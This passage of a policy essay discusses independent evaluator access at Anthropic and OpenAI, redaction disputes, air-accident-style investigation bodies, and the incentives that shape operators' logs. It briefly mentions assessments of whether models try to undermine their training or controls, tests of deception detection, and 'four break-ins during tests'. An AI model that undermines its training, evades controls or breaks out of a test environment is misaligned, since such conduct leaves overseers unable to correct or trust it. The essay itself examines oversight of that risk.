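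Anthropic has also given METR broader access for continuing risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

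These terms are better than the previous ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked their review for METR or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but a company with that power can make sure that readers see only the reviews it likes.

METR's first results under the new access came out in November and covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence.

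METR also publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator under contract can therefore contradict the company, although readers of the redacted report have to take much of the evaluator's reasoning on trust. One remedy would be to give the regulator the full report, so an official could judge whether the redactions protected trade secrets or hid something embarrassing.

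OpenAI announced its own pilot in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give their terms, which are more limited than METR's at Anthropic:

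| Assessor and company | Staff and length | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, incidents | Eight weeks, extendable | Four break-ins during tests |
| METR at Anthropic, risk assessments | Six people, employee-like access | Risks from Anthropic's models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their training or controls |
| Transluce at OpenAI | On site for six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior |

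OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. The dispute became public within weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding.

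Apollo had secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Any contract of this kind should include that right, because otherwise a company could narrow the assessment and still advertise it as independent.

The scope matters even more when an evaluator investigates a particular failure. If the insurer hired an evaluator to examine "the supplier's date-reading software", the evaluator might never learn that the insurer had switched off its own refusal-rate alarm. The regulator should therefore choose the evaluator and set the scope, even if the insurer pays.

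### A public body with custody of the record

After a serious air accident, a public body takes charge of the flight recorders and leads the investigation. The first national agency for investigating air accidents dates from 1915. Such a body can compel evidence from several companies and examine how their mistakes combined. The date fault might involve a supplier that changed its software, an insurer that skipped its tests, and a regulator whose licence never required tests after an update.

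A regulator can't credibly judge its own part in a failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board is separate from the aviation regulator for this reason. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents.

Public ownership alone does not make an investigator independent. When the UK AI Security Institute reported on Mythos 5, it was investigating its own test, in which it had deliberately left internet access on. This was the institute's standard practice at the time, but it has since changed.

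National investigations can take months or years, which is too slow for most software faults. The agency would also need specialists to run and examine the AI. Investigators can take a flight recorder away, but a frontier model needs so much computing power that they might have to study a sealed copy on the operator's machines. The insurer's AI may be small enough to run on the agency's own computers. In either case, once investigators have custody of a copy, the operator can repair the live system.

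The insurer could investigate an isolated wrong payment itself. The 9,000 refusals justify an evaluator chosen by the regulator, since the insurer has an interest in blaming its supplier. If the AI wrongly cancelled home policies and families lost uninsured houses in a fire, a public body should take over the investigation. The licence should set these thresholds in advance, so that the insurer can't choose its own investigator after it learns how bad the fault is.

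### Blame and what operators write down

People tell investigators more if they can't lose their jobs over their answers. Winfield and colleagues report that EU rules reserve the information from major air-accident investigations for improving safety, and nobody may use it to punish individuals or sue organisations. However, the rules let a court or another competent authority order disclosure if the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations. Anthropic similarly described its July review as part of a "blameless postmortem culture".

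Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Researchers call it a "moral crumple zone" when a human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure. Without a log, the Bristol manager's theory would have left the upset worker with the blame. At the insurer, managers might blame an adjuster who approved one bad refusal and never ask why the AI produced 9,000.

The argument for punishment is that an operator that is never punished for its mistakes has less reason to prevent them. There is also a risk that a company conducting a blameless inquiry into itself may be excusing its own decisions. Customers should get their money back whether or not anyone was at fault.

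Heavy penalties encourage operators to keep sparse records. The insurer might log only the required fields, discuss its doubts by phone and delete files on the first permitted day. A note that the AI was unsure how to read a date would help investigators a great deal, but if such notes were optional, the insurer's lawyers might well advise leaving them out.

With no penalties, staff might write more freely, but the insurer would have little financial reason to keep a damaging record. Badly set penalties can also encourage an operator to lose records. If an entry would prove a fault that carries a fine of $2 million, and the fine for losing the entry is $50,000, an operator that cared only about money would lose the entry. The penalty for a missing record therefore has to be at least as large as the penalty for what the record could have shown, unless the operator can prove that the loss was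 innocent.

The regulator can combine the two approaches by treating testimony and logs differently. It could bar the use of interviews and internal analysis in disciplinary or penalty cases, while leaving the recorder's log open to courts and officials. Staff could then admit that they had skipped a test without having the admission used against them in those cases, and the insurer could still be fined if the log showed that the test was skipped. Since the insurer will otherwise have a reason to log as little as possible, the regulator should list the required fields in the licence, including the date exactly as the AI read it.
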